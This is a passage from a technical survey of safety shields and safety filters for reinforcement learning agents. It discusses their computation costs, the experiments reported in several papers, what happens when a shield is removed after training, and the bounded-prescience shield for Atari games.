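Convergence also doesn't determine how good the resulting policy is. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question for safety filters, which do the same job as shields but work on the original system instead of a finite abstraction. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the agent out of the winning region. Any policy that runs behind this filter takes only safe actions, so it cannot earn more reward than the best safe policy. The best safe policy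 passes through the filter unchanged, so in the long run the agent can still earn as much as that policy, provided that the filter stays in place after training. A classical shield built on a crude abstraction is not perfect in this sense, so the best policy behind it may earn less than the best safe policy.

### What a shield costs per step

Alshiekh and colleagues designed their shields for use throughout training. A finished shield adds very little work to each step because it only looks up the allowed actions and then its own next state. For the water tank, with 602 game states and two actions, the table has about 1,200 entries. The calculation that produces the table runs only once, however long training lasts. Probabilistic shields work the same way, using a table of stored risks.

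The shield also has to translate each observation into a state of its model. In a grid world this can be as simple as reading the agent's coordinates. Most of the work is building the model and computing the table, which engineers do before the first training step.

### Experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in five small environments, using a desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

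| Environment | What the shield prevents | Learning algorithm | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of 9 × 9 cells | Hitting a wall | Q-learning with a table of values | Under 2 seconds |
| Grid of 15 × 9 cells with a moving obstacle | Hitting a wall or the obstacle | Q-learning with a table of values | Under 2 seconds |
| Simulated car in an area of 480 × 480 pixels | Hitting a wall | Deep Q-network | 2 seconds |
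| Water tank | Overflowing, running dry or changing the valve too soon | Q-learning and a close relative, SARSA | Under 1 second |
| Pac-Man-like maze of 18 × 5 cells | Colliding with the ghost | Q-learning with approximate values | Under 7 seconds |

In both grids, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order. In the smaller one, the shielded agent ranked three actions at a time and received penalties for corrected choices. It tended to learn faster than the unshielded agents, including one with large penalties for unsafe actions, and only the unshielded agents had negative rewards. The experiment in the larger grid compared different kinds of post-shield. The agent found the optimal path only when it ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections. Otherwise, it settled on a worse route. Penalties help the agent learn which actions are unsafe, but they can also make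 its solution to the task worse.

The car had to drive clockwise around a block, moving 3 pixels per step and turning by at most 7.5 degrees. Its eight sensors detected walls less than 60 pixels away. The unshielded car improved but was still crashing at the end of the experiment, while the shielded car learned faster and never crashed. For the water tank, all the agents found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found one much sooner.

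In the maze, the agent had to visit every cell while avoiding one ghost, and the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode onwards. The game only loosely resembles the Atari versions of Pac-Man. The maze has 90 cells, so the agent and the ghost can occupy at most 90 × 90 = 8,100 combinations of positions.

Könighofer and colleagues ran two demonstrations with delivery drones in grid worlds, using pre-shields and a version of PPO that accepts masks. In the first, a second drone shared the airspace, and the shield treated it as an opponent trying to cause a collision. Averaged over five runs, the unshielded agent eventually earned a reward similar to the shielded agent's, but it had many collisions along the way. The shielded agent had none and needed only a fraction of the training time, because it did not have to learn to avoid the other drone.

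In the second demonstration, wind blew the drone off course with a probability of 5%. The researchers compared an unshielded agent with agents whose shields limited the risk of a crash over 20 steps to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. The unshielded agent learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings where crashes were relatively likely. The agents with limits of 0.03 and 0.05 also flew between the buildings but stayed slightly further from them, and they learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded agent. The agent with a limit of 0 had to fly all the way around a building, which lowered its final reward.

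Pranger and Könighofer's software, TempestPy, aims to make such experiments easier to set up. It connects Tempest, an existing program that computes shields, to Gymnasium, a standard Python interface between environments and learning algorithms. Before this, users had to read Tempest's output table into their training program themselves. TempestPy comes with a collection of grid worlds, MiniGridSafe, for which the workflow has three steps:

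1. One command translates the grid world into a formal model.
2. TempestPy calculates the risk of every action in every state of the model, and the user sets a threshold.
3. A wrapper around the environment supplies the resulting mask to the learning algorithm at every step.

For other environments, the user has to write the model and a function that maps observations to its states.

In one test, the agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava, where it had a 0.1 probability of slipping sideways. Shielded agents with a risk threshold of 0.01 or 0.001 soon earned high rewards and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training. In another test, an opponent patrolled the grid and the risk threshold was zero. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, but the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent.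 The results of both tests are averages over five runs.

TempestPy works on explicit-state models, which store every state separately. Pranger and Könighofer say this restricts it to small state spaces, and they plan to add methods that represent many states at once.

### When a shield helps learning, and when it does not

The agents in these experiments mostly learned faster with a shield. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) show one reason in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. They trained agents in six grid environments with rare rewards, where the agent could observe only part of its surroundings. In one environment, a maze with traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, the same random agent reached the goal after about 47 steps. A shielded agent can therefore reach the goal by chance early in training,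 which gives it a reward to learn from.

A shield can also make an agent explore more. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on Frozen Lake, a grid with holes. The agent slips 5% of the time, loses 1 point for falling into a hole and gains 1 point for reaching the goal. The unshielded agent stayed in the safe area near the start and never learned to complete the task, while the shielded agent succeeded.

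A shield helps more when unsafe actions interfere with the task more often. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two tasks, with a filter that simulated the car's path ahead before allowing each action. In five runs of each task, the car never broke a safety rule. In the first, the car had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. Going faster made hitting the wall more likely, and the filter sped up learning considerably. In the second, the car had to reach a goal among pillars. The shortest path was often clear, and the filter made less difference. Carr and colleagues likewise found little benefit in the Evade environment, where the shield rarely intervened and the actions it blocked seldom led to a collision.

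Shields can also slow learning. Könighofer and colleagues point out that visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task and generalise, and that a restrictive shield may prevent it from finding the best policy. A post-shield can slow exploration by overriding the agent's choices. A strict shield can also lower the final reward, as it did for the drone that had to take a longer route.

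All these results come from environments for which the researchers had a suitable model or, in the case of Oh and colleagues, a simulator. Even then, as an example from Könighofer and colleagues shows, a shield can keep an agent out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system recognises the obstacle.

### Removing the shield after training

An agent trained behind a shield may be unsafe without it. Carr and colleagues measured this by switching the shield off after the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, either suddenly or gradually. In the gradual version, the shield was active with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. Each episode could contain at most one violation, and the figures are averages over the six environments:

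| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

The agents that lost their shield suddenly were safer than those that had never had one, but they still committed hundreds of violations. Fading the shield out worked much better, because the agent could occasionally take an unsafe action and learn from the negative reward. But allowing these violations gives up the shield's safety guarantee.

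More recent work on robots shows how large the effect can be. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained teams of simulated robots behind a filter that prevented collisions. In their hardest training setting, with three robots and four obstacles, a policy trained with a standard algorithm had collisions in 98.3% of episodes once they removed the filter. They identify two causes. Action aliasing led the algorithm to overvalue unsafe actions that the filter had corrected. The filter had also kept the robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contained no examples of how to get out of one.

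To address the first cause, the researchers used an algorithm that learns only from the actions the robots actually carried out, and collisions fell to 8% of episodes. To address the second, they generated artificial near-collision states and trained the policy to copy the filter's response to each. With both changes, the three robots had no collisions, but when the researchers used the same policy for 16 robots, collisions occurred in 7% of episodes. A rival method that penalises robots for approaching obstacles and for triggering the filter had collisions in 44% of episodes with three robots, and only 11% of its robots reached their goals.

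Like this filter, a classical shield keeps dangerous states out of the training data. Its table could be used to teach the agent in the same way, because a program can look up any state without the agent visiting it. The comparison is inexact because the filter is not a classical shield and the robots' actions are continuous.

Other researchers recommend keeping the safety mechanism after training. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantee applies to the corrected actions, not to the policy alone. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, because the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, found that adding a filter only after training often makes an agent perform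 worse, and that training with the filter lets the agent adapt to it. A classical shield is easy to keep, because the table computed before training also works afterwards, with the same small amount of computation per step.

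## Why a shield cannot be computed in advance for an Atari game

A finished shield needs almost no computation at each step, but engineers have to compute its table first. How long this takes depends on the safety rule and the model of the environment. For Atari games, the rules are usually simple. The difficulty is the model, because the games do not come with one and it would have far too many states.

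### How the cost grows

To compute a shield, a program first turns the safety rule into an automaton, which can be very large even when the rule is short. Suppose an on/off valve must always repeat the setting it had n seconds earlier. Each extra second adds only one X operator to the formula, but the automaton must store the last n settings, which have 2ⁿ possible combinations. For n = 20, that is more than a million. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length m, roughly as 2 to the power of 2ᵐ. Ignoring constants, that is 65,536 states for m = 4 and more than 4 billion for m = 5.

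The size of the safety automaton hardly matters for Atari. Giacobbe and Kroening wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games, and each property marks some states of the game as unsafe. For example, the automaton for "the gun never overheats" in Assault has one safe state and one error state, however complicated the game is.

The step that takes the most computation is solving the safety game, which combines the automaton with the model of the environment. Könighofer and colleagues note in their review that this takes time linear in the size of the game's graph, meaning its states and the transitions between them. For a probabilistic shield, the computation time is linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the number of steps h. With a million states, 18 actions and h = 10, a computer must calculate 180 million risks, which is manageable.

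But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of things the model describes. The game for the water tank has about 600 states. A single model of two such tanks has about 600² = 360,000, and one of five tanks has about 7.8 × 10¹³. The algorithm that computes a shield is linear in the number of states, but the number of states is exponential in the number of variables. This is why *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes the computation needed to produce a shield in advance as exponential.

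### The largest models so far

The review says that the best shielding methods can handle "billions of states". It cites Jansen and colleagues, who computed shields for a version of Pac-Man from a Berkeley artificial intelligence course. Their largest maze measured 27 × 25 cells and had four ghosts. A full model of this game has roughly 10⁵⁰ states, while the model the researchers used for safety has roughly 10¹², or a thousand billion.

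Most of the reduction came from leaving out the dots that the player collects. Each dot is either present or eaten, so each one doubles the number of states, and a factor of 10³⁸ corresponds to about 126 dots. The dots affect the score but not whether a ghost catches the player.

Even the reduced model was too large to solve all at once. Storing a single bit for each of 10¹² states would take 125 gigabytes, and the researchers' computer had 16. They therefore handled each decision separately, using a program that built a small model of the states reachable within ten steps and calculated the risk. This was possible because their shield never blocks the safest action, so the lowest possible risk in one state does not depend on what the shield blocks in another.

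They also calculated the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results. If one ghost catches the player with probability p and another, independently, with probability q, the probability that at least one does is p + q − pq. They left out ghosts too far away to reach the player within ten steps.

The results for four mazes, with times for a single processor core, were as follows. The winning rates come from 300 training games.

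| Maze | Ghosts | Separate checks | Time | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 1 hour | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% |

Jansen and colleagues say the small models have roughly a million states each. The checks for the largest maze took 0.07 seconds on average, which is very fast for a model of that size, so many of the models may have been smaller.

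Nobody therefore solved the model of billions of states as a whole. The resulting shield also gives a weaker guarantee than a classical one, because it covers only the next ten steps, while a classical shield has no such limit. Deleting one state from the safety game can lead to the deletion of another any distance away, so a program cannot in general solve the game by looking only at small neighbourhoods.

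The weaker guarantee did not always protect the player in the larger mazes. Jansen and colleagues report that with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to stop the ghosts from surrounding the player. In the largest maze, the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340, but the agent never won. Treating the ghosts separately may have contributed. If the player is in a corridor with a ghost at each end, it can escape from either ghost alone by moving towards the other, so each separate calculation can give a low risk even though the player is trapped.

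Another way to save work is to shield only the states that matter most. Jansen and colleagues shielded a forklift in a simulated warehouse only at the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. Without a shield, the forklift completed 16% of its runs. It completed 31% with shields at two crossings, 59% with four and 71% with eight. Shielding more places made little difference. This approach requires engineers to know in advance which states are dangerous.

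### Computing only what lies ahead

The Pac-Man shield covers every position in the maze, including many that the agent never visits. A look-ahead shield avoids this by simulating possible futures from the agent's current state instead of using a table computed in advance. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) presents such a method for settings in which an agent has time to spare between decisions, such as a robot driving down a corridor with no decision to make until it reaches the end.

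They tested the method, online shielding, on a two-player version of Snake, in which each player steers a growing snake towards apples. A snake can change direction only at junctions. While the agent's snake moves along a corridor, the shield does the following:

1. It builds a model of everything that the other snake could do before the agent reaches the next junction, with a probability for each choice.
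2. It extends the model by h further steps, during which both snakes can make choices.
3. It calculates the lowest possible probability of a collision for each direction that the agent could take at the junction.
4. When the agent arrives, it blocks the directions that are too risky compared with the safest one.

If the other snake makes a choice in the meantime, the shield can repeat the calculation without the possibilities that this has ruled out.

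The researchers timed 200 such calculations for each setting on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. With h up to 17, every calculation took less than a second. With h = 20, the average was below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. Near h = 30, the average was more than ten seconds and the slowest calculations took minutes. The time therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps, but it hardly depends on the length of the snakes, although the number of possible game positions grows exponentially with their length. With h = 15, the shielded agent never lost through a collision during training. After training, it won about 96% of its games with the shield still in place, while an agent without a shield won about 54%.

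Online shielding thus avoids going through every state of a large game. But it relies on decisions being rare. A snake makes only a few in 17 steps, while an Atari agent makes one at every environment step. Könighofer and colleagues (2022) say that online shielding would probably not be applicable where every state requires a decision, because there would be almost no time for the calculation and the models of the near future would become too large. Pausing the emulator during training would give the shield time to calculate, but it would make training longer and would not make the models smaller.

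Online shielding still requires a transition model. For Snake, the researchers supplied a map of the corridors and probabilities for the other player's choices. The program explored only part of the resulting model, but it could not have explored any of it without the rules of the game.

### Counting the states of an Atari game

The working memory of the Atari 2600 holds 1,024 bits, so it has up to

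2¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸

possible states. The full state of a game also includes a set of registers and timers, which raise the number further. No computer could list this many states, let alone solve a game on them.

However, this number is an upper bound, and far fewer states are reachable in play. A byte that holds the number of lives, for example, takes only a few of its 256 possible values, and many combinations of values never occur.

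Counting the agent's choices gives another upper bound. If the game has no randomness, an agent with 18 actions can reach at most 18ᵗ different states after t decisions. This bound helps only at the beginning of a game, because 18ᵗ exceeds 2¹⁰²⁴ after 246 decisions, or about 16 seconds of play. Neither bound gives the actual number of states in a particular game, and nobody can list the reachable ones without exploring the game.

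A few variables are enough to exceed the models that researchers have handled. Five bytes that vary freely have 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² combinations, about as many as the Pac-Man model that Jansen and colleagues had to split up. Three objects that can each be anywhere on the 160 × 210 screen have 33,600³ ≈ 3.8 × 10¹³ combinations of positions, even without their speeds. Objects in real games are usually less free to move, and a safety model can leave out the score and the scenery. But for a rule such as "never get hit", the model has to include the positions and movements of the player, the enemies and their shots.

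Checking a trained agent is much easier than computing a shield. Giacobbe and Kroening tested trained agents by going through every game that could follow from the random number of "do nothing" commands at the start. Each agent always takes the same action in a given state, so each starting position leads to a single game. A classical shield has to cover every action that a learning agent might try, so the number of possible games multiplies at each decision.

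### The missing model

A program cannot solve even a small safety game without knowing which states can follow each action. The Arcade Learning Environment, the software around the Atari emulator, does not provide this information. As Giacobbe and Kroening describe, it sends the agent's action to the emulator, then reads the screen and two memory addresses, which hold the score and the number of lives. It treats nearly everything else as a black box.

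The emulator's source code is public, but it describes the console, not the games. The rules of Assault are in the machine code on the cartridge, which does not directly show which bytes represent the gun's heat or an enemy's position.

The emulator can still calculate what happens next from any single state. In principle, a program could load every possible state, try all 18 actions and record the results, but there are far too many states for this. An abstraction would reduce the number by treating many states as one, but it would have to allow for everything that can happen in any of them, or the shield's guarantee would fail.

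Suppose an abstraction of Assault groups together all states in which the gun's heat bar is three-quarters full. Engineers could load a thousand of these states, fire a shot in each and measure how far the bar rises. But if the bar rises further in a state they did not try, the abstraction is wrong, and the shield may allow a shot that overheats the gun. To rule this out, they would have to reason about the game's code instead of just running it.

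Giacobbe and Kroening concluded in 2021 that complete models of Atari games were not available and that abstractions were hard to construct automatically. They therefore ruled out verification methods that work on a mathematical description of the environment.

Other environments have the same problem, though often in a milder form. Pranger and Könighofer regard writing the model as the main remaining obstacle to using shields. The user must know a specialised modelling language and work out which details matter for safety, except in the grid worlds that come with TempestPy. They plan to add automatic translation for other libraries, including one for robotics and one for multi-agent environments.

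### When the agent sees only the picture

A shield needs the current state of the game to look up an action in its table. An Atari agent receives only the picture, which does not always determine the state.

One answer is to use the whole history as the state. Giacobbe and Kroening point out that because the original games have no randomness, a list of all the pictures and actions so far can replace the hidden state. The game then becomes an ordinary Markov decision process with a finite but very large number of states. With 18 actions, there are about 3.6 × 10¹² possible sequences of just ten decisions.

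In a simulator, the shield could instead read the console's memory, even if the agent cannot. This would give it nearly the whole state, although engineers would still have to find out what the bytes mean. A physical robot has no such memory, so a shield that depends on it would be a less useful test of real-world methods.

If the shield cannot observe the state, it can keep track of all the states that the environment might be in. Carr and colleagues used this approach in the 2022 experiments in which they faded out the shield. In one of their environments, a maze with traps called Obstacle, the agent does not know exactly where it starts or how far each move takes it. It can observe only whether it has reached a trap or the exit. The shield therefore stores the set of cells in which the agent could be, and updates the set after each step:

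1. It finds every cell that the agent could have reached by taking its last action from any cell in the set.
2. It removes the cells that do not fit the new observation.

The shield then has to find actions that are safe in every cell the agent might still be in. This requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not of how likely they are. If the rule only requires the agent to avoid certain states, the model may also include transitions that never happen, as an abstraction may in the ordinary case.

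However, the table now needs an entry for each set of states instead of each state. A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets. The smallest version of Obstacle has 37 states and therefore about 137 billion such sets, although most of them never arise. Finding a safe policy in this setting is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. Practical methods are often faster. Carr and colleagues computed shields for six environments with 37 to 5,976 states, and each shield took 2 to 167 seconds.

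*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) tries to go further by dividing the model into parts, such as the quarters of a maze, and computing a separate shield for each. Each part also includes the cells just beyond its border, where its own calculation stops and the neighbouring part takes over. The agent may take an action only if every shield allows it. If the parts together cover every state and every possible starting point, the agent never enters an unsafe state.

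They ran the calculations on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory and gave up after 100,000 seconds, or nearly 28 hours.

| Environment | States in the whole model | Time for the whole model | States in a part | Time for all parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 seconds | 101 | 1,504 seconds |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | Gave up | 145 | 1,605 seconds |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 seconds | 2,501 | 213 seconds |
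| Evade, 10 × 10 | 16,391 | Gave up | 7,121 | 1,609 seconds |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Gave up | 10,032 | 4,601 seconds |

In Evade, the agent must escape from a faster robot, and in Intercept it must catch a robot before it gets away. The paper describes the improvement as two orders of magnitude, but the sizes in the table show a smaller gain. The largest model solved as a whole has 10,368 states, and the largest solved in parts has 49,235, about five times as many. The researchers also computed a shield for a larger version of Evade, but its full size is unknown because the whole-model calculation did not finish.

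Agents with divided shields committed no violations. They succeeded in 75% of their runs during training, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield, but both groups reached 95% by the end.

The difficulty of computing a shield depends on more than the number of states. Obstacle became too difficult at 401 states, while Evade was still solvable at 10,368. In Obstacle, nearly all the cells look the same to the agent, so it can be unsure which of many cells it is in. Atari frames show much more, and a few consecutive frames may leave little doubt about the state. Partial observability could therefore add only a modest amount of computation for some games. But the model is already too large without it, and even the largest model in the table is tiny compared with the Pac-Man model.

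Carr and colleagues chose the divisions by hand to suit the layout of each environment. They suggest that an algorithm could instead look for groups of states with few transitions between them. Such an algorithm would need the graph of transitions, which is not available for an Atari game.

### Possible ways around these obstacles

Symbolic methods can handle large sets of states by representing each set with a formula or a compact diagram instead of listing its members. For example, the condition "the first bit is 0" describes 2¹⁰²³ states of the Atari's memory. The elimination algorithm can work on such descriptions and delete huge sets of states in a single operation. Engineers have used symbolic methods since about 1990 to check hardware designs with more than 10²⁰ states.

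A large number of states does not by itself prove that a shield is impossible to compute, because symbolic methods can describe a set of states with a formula instead of listing them. But if the safe states follow no regular pattern, the formula can become about as long as the list. To use these methods on an Atari game, engineers would also need to express the game's rules as formulas.

In principle, a program could translate the code on the cartridge into a formula for these rules. The code is short, but the console repeats much of it. Its processor completes about 20,000 clock cycles per frame, or 80,000 in an environment step of four frames, and the formula for a single step would have to cover all of them. It would also have to describe how the game draws pixels through the video chip, because Giacobbe and Kroening's rule for Assault refers to the colours of certain pixels. Such a translation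 is possible for a finite program, but the result might be too complicated for symbolic methods to handle.

For a simple rule, engineers can write a small abstraction by hand. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the heat of the gun in Assault runs from 0 to 10, the gun overheats at 10, firing raises the heat by at most 2 per step, and holding fire never raises it. The model then needs only 11 states, and the shield allows firing when the heat is 7 or below. Engineers would have to establish the real numbers from the game, and the guarantee would depend on getting them right.

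Sticky actions complicate even this example, because the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action and may keep firing after the agent has decided to stop. A classical shield must prevent overheating even in the worst case, in which the emulator repeats the shot forever. If holding down the button keeps the gun firing, the first shot could then lead to overheating, so the shield would never let the agent fire. A probabilistic shield could allow firing, because a long run of repeats is extremely unlikely.

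The method is also harder to apply when the rule is more demanding. An abstraction for overheating can ignore the enemies, but one for "never get hit" has to include them. Engineers would have to write a new abstraction for each game, and often for each rule.

An AI system could take over much of this work by writing code for an abstraction, which is a simplified copy of the game. Giacobbe and Kroening wrote in 2021 that abstractions are hard to construct automatically, but AI systems have since become much better at programming. The lack of a model may therefore be a less lasting obstacle than the number of states.

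A model for a shield has to meet a stricter standard than predicting well. It may include events that never happen in the game, but it must not leave out any that can. A program that correctly reproduces a million recorded steps may still omit a rare event that none of them contains. An AI system might be able to prove that its model covers everything the cartridge's code can do, and a proof checker could confirm the proof, but the proof would have to deal with the same machine code and video chip as a direct translation. Even with a correct model, engineers would have to solve the safety game on it, which would be practical only if the model were small or had a structure that symbolic methods could exploit.

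## The bounded-prescience shield, which looks ahead in the emulator

The Atari emulator can calculate what follows from any single state and return to a saved state, although it does not list the rules of a game. Giacobbe and Kroening used these two features to build the bounded-prescience shield, which runs the game a few steps forward in the emulator, checks whether anything unsafe happens, and rewinds to try other actions if it does. Engineers don't have to write a model or compute a table. In the conference abstract, Giacobbe and Kroening compare the method to a rudimentary chess program, which tries combinations of moves up to some depth before it makes one.

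The paper illustrates the bounded-prescience shield with Freeway, in which the player guides a bird across a busy road. The shield allows both "up" and "down" when there is a gap in the traffic, but blocks "up" when that move would put the bird in front of a car.

The shield uses the real environment in place of a model, so it avoids errors from an inaccurate abstraction. It can still fail if a program labels an unsafe state as safe, or if the danger lies further ahead than the shield searches.

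### The safety properties

The full paper gives 43 safety properties for about 30 games, and the conference abstract gives 42 for 31 games. Giacobbe and Kroening call their choice of properties highly subjective, but believe that a highly reliable agent should always satisfy all of them.

Many of the properties forbid losing a life. In *bounded-prescience*, the code released with the paper, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues also list more specific events, such as letting the opponent score in Ice Hockey or having a carrot eaten in Gopher. One property forbids a Boxing match from ending without a knockout of the opponent. It meets the definition of a safety property, though it sounds more like a goal, because the failure is final once the match is over.

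For each property, a program called a labelling function marks every state as safe or unsafe. Giacobbe and Kroening based their labelling functions on three sources of information:

- **Lives.** A state is unsafe if the life counter is lower than in the previous state.
- **Score.** In Boxing, the agent loses a point for each hit it takes, and 100 hits knock it out. The program adds up the negative rewards and marks the state as unsafe when the total reaches −100.
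- **Pixels.** In Assault, the life counter cannot distinguish overheating from getting shot, so the program checks the colours of certain pixels instead. For other properties, it tracks the positions of objects on the screen.

The graphics are simple enough for the pixel checks to run in real time. But these checks took the most work to write, and the researchers consider them the most error-prone.

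The paper defines two classes of properties that are much easier to satisfy than others. A property is *shallow* if every violation results from recent actions, meaning that the agent could still have stayed safe from some state at most 10 frames earlier. Two examples are avoiding overheating in Assault and staying on the court in Double Dunk, a basketball game. A player who steps off the court could have turned back a few frames earlier.

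A property is *minimal* if an agent must satisfy it to score at least 10% of the human level. The researchers measure scores on the scale

100 × (R − R_random) / (R_human − R_random)

where R is the agent's average score, R_random is that of an agent that moves at random, and R_human is a recorded average for human players. Random play therefore scores 0 and human play scores 100. In Bowling, for example, an agent that misses all the pins scores almost nothing, so "never miss all the pins" is a minimal property. It is not shallow, because the throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames before the miss itself. The conference abstract defines the class differently, as the properties that random agents satisfy more than half the time.

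The remaining properties can be very hard to satisfy. Under another rule for Bowling, any failure to score a strike counts as a violation, which few human players could avoid for a whole game. An agent that violates many properties is therefore not necessarily reckless.

### Testing the trained agents

Before building the shield, the researchers tested how safe existing agents were. They compared 29 algorithms by how often each ranked among the top five on a game, then chose from those that had trained agents available. This gave them Rainbow and three others: A3C, which trains several copies of an agent in parallel; Ape-X, which collects experience from many copies of a game at once; and IQN, a relative of DQN that estimates the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average. They also added DQN, and because some algorithms had more than one implementation, they tested seven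 agents in total.

Each agent played every game from 30 starting states, which differed in the number of "do nothing" commands sent before the agent took over. Each start leads to exactly one playthrough, so the 30 playthroughs cover everything that could happen under this source of randomness. A property counted as satisfied only if none of the 30 playthroughs violated it.

This is stronger evidence than a random sample of games, but each game lasted at most five minutes, and the starting states differed only by a short wait. With sticky actions, the emulator could repeat an action at any frame, so 30 games would be far too few to cover every possibility.

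There were 301 tests, one for each pairing of the seven agents with the 43 properties, and the agent satisfied the property in only 72 of them (24%). All seven agents violated 24 of the properties. Only four properties were satisfied by all seven, and three of those were minimal. In most tests, either all 30 games were safe or none were.

IQN had the most safe games, but no algorithm reached 50%. The paper concludes that most agents satisfy most of the properties most of the time and that violations are relatively rare. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the test results if it refers to whole games. It may hold for individual moments, since agents sometimes handled complicated dangers correctly and then failed in simple situations.

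Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, with a correlation of 0.69 between reward and the share of safe games, but maximising the score did not ensure safety. Agents that differed only in their implementation of the same algorithm also differed in safety, which the researchers take as a sign that safety depends on details nobody understands well.

### How the shield searches

The shield searches H steps ahead, where H is the look-ahead bound. It relies on the fact that the final layer of each agent's neural network gives every action a score, which ranks the actions from most to least preferred. At each decision, the search works as follows:

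1. The shield saves the emulator's state.
2. It simulates H steps in which the agent always takes its preferred action, and the labelling function checks each state.
3. If all the states are safe, the agent takes its preferred action in the real game.
4. If one of them is unsafe, the shield restores an earlier state and tries the agent's next choice there. It continues until it finds a safe path of H steps or has tried every possibility.
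5. If it finds a safe path, the agent takes the most preferred action that begins one. If there is no safe path, the agent takes the action it originally wanted.

The shield also remembers unsafe paths, so it does not have to explore them again at the next decision.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gun in Assault overheats when its heat reaches 10. Each shot adds 2, and each step without a shot subtracts 1. The heat is now 7, H is 3, and the agent prefers firing to doing nothing. The shield first simulates two shots, which raise the heat to 9 and then 11, so the gun overheats. It goes back to the state after the first shot and tries doing nothing, which lowers the heat to 8. Another shot would raise it to 10, so the shield rejects that too and tries doing nothing again, which lowers the heat to 7. The path "fire, do nothing, do nothing" is safe, so the shield lets the agent fire.

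At the next decision, the heat is 9 and the agent selects fire again. The shield has already determined that this would overheat the gun and has simulated two steps of doing nothing, so it only has to extend that path by one step. A shot at the end would raise the heat from 7 to 9, which is safe, so the shield makes the agent do nothing for now.

In this example, the shield steps in only when the next shot would cause a violation. An action passes if at least one continuation is safe. The paper's introduction describes a stricter rule, under which every continuation must be safe, but the formal definition later in the paper does not match this. The stricter rule would also be impractical. At a heat of 7, even doing nothing would fail, because it would lower the heat only to 6, and two shots would then raise it to 10.

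### What bounded safety guarantees

The shield guarantees a form of bounded safety. Let Safe_H(s) be the set of actions that begin at least one path from state s on which the next H steps are all safe. A policy π is bounded safe with bound H if, in every state s,

π(s) ∈ Safe_H(s) or Safe_H(s) is empty.

The agent always chooses an action that can be followed by safe actions up to the bound, if one exists. If none exists, any action satisfies the definition, including one that immediately causes a violation.

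The bounded-prescience shield is closely related to the safety game behind a classical shield. After i rounds of the elimination algorithm, the remaining set Wᵢ contains the states from which the agent can stay safe for at least i more steps. A classical shield allows an action only if it leads to the winning region W, the set that remains when the algorithm finishes. The bounded-prescience shield allows an action if it leads to a state in Wᵢ with i = H − 1, where H is the number of steps it looks ahead. It tests this for the currently available actions instead of computing the whole set.

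Since W is contained in each of the earlier sets, the bounded-prescience shield never blocks an action that a classical shield based on the exact game would allow. Its only possible mistake is to allow an action that leads to a state where the agent can stay safe for a few more steps but not forever.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that must surface before its oxygen runs out. If H is 5 and the submarine is 12 steps below the surface with enough oxygen for exactly 12 steps, it must turn back now. The agent instead chooses to dive deeper to chase an enemy. The shield simulates five steps, finds that the submarine still has oxygen, and allows the dive. After one step, the submarine is 13 steps from the surface with oxygen for 11, so it can no longer surface in time. The shield continues to find safe five-step paths until the oxygen has almost run out. Then every path ends in a violation,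 the shield allows whatever action the agent chooses, and the submarine is lost without the shield having blocked any action.

A safe five-step path at one decision therefore does not guarantee another at the next. After the agent takes the first step, only four steps of the old path remain, and there may be no safe way to extend them. A classical shield avoids this problem because every state in W has an action that leads to another state in W.

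For shallow properties, a bounded shield keeps the agent as safe as a classical shield does if the bound is long enough. Once a violation of a shallow property becomes unavoidable, it happens within about 10 frames, so a shield that searches slightly further than this can detect every hopeless state before the agent enters it. An agent that starts in a state from which it can stay safe will then stay safe for the rest of the game.

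This reasoning assumes that the emulator responds in the real game exactly as it did in the simulation. Sticky actions can break this assumption, because the emulator may repeat an earlier action when it did not in the search. The shield would then have to consider every possible pattern of repeats as well as the agent's choices.

### Results with a bound of five steps

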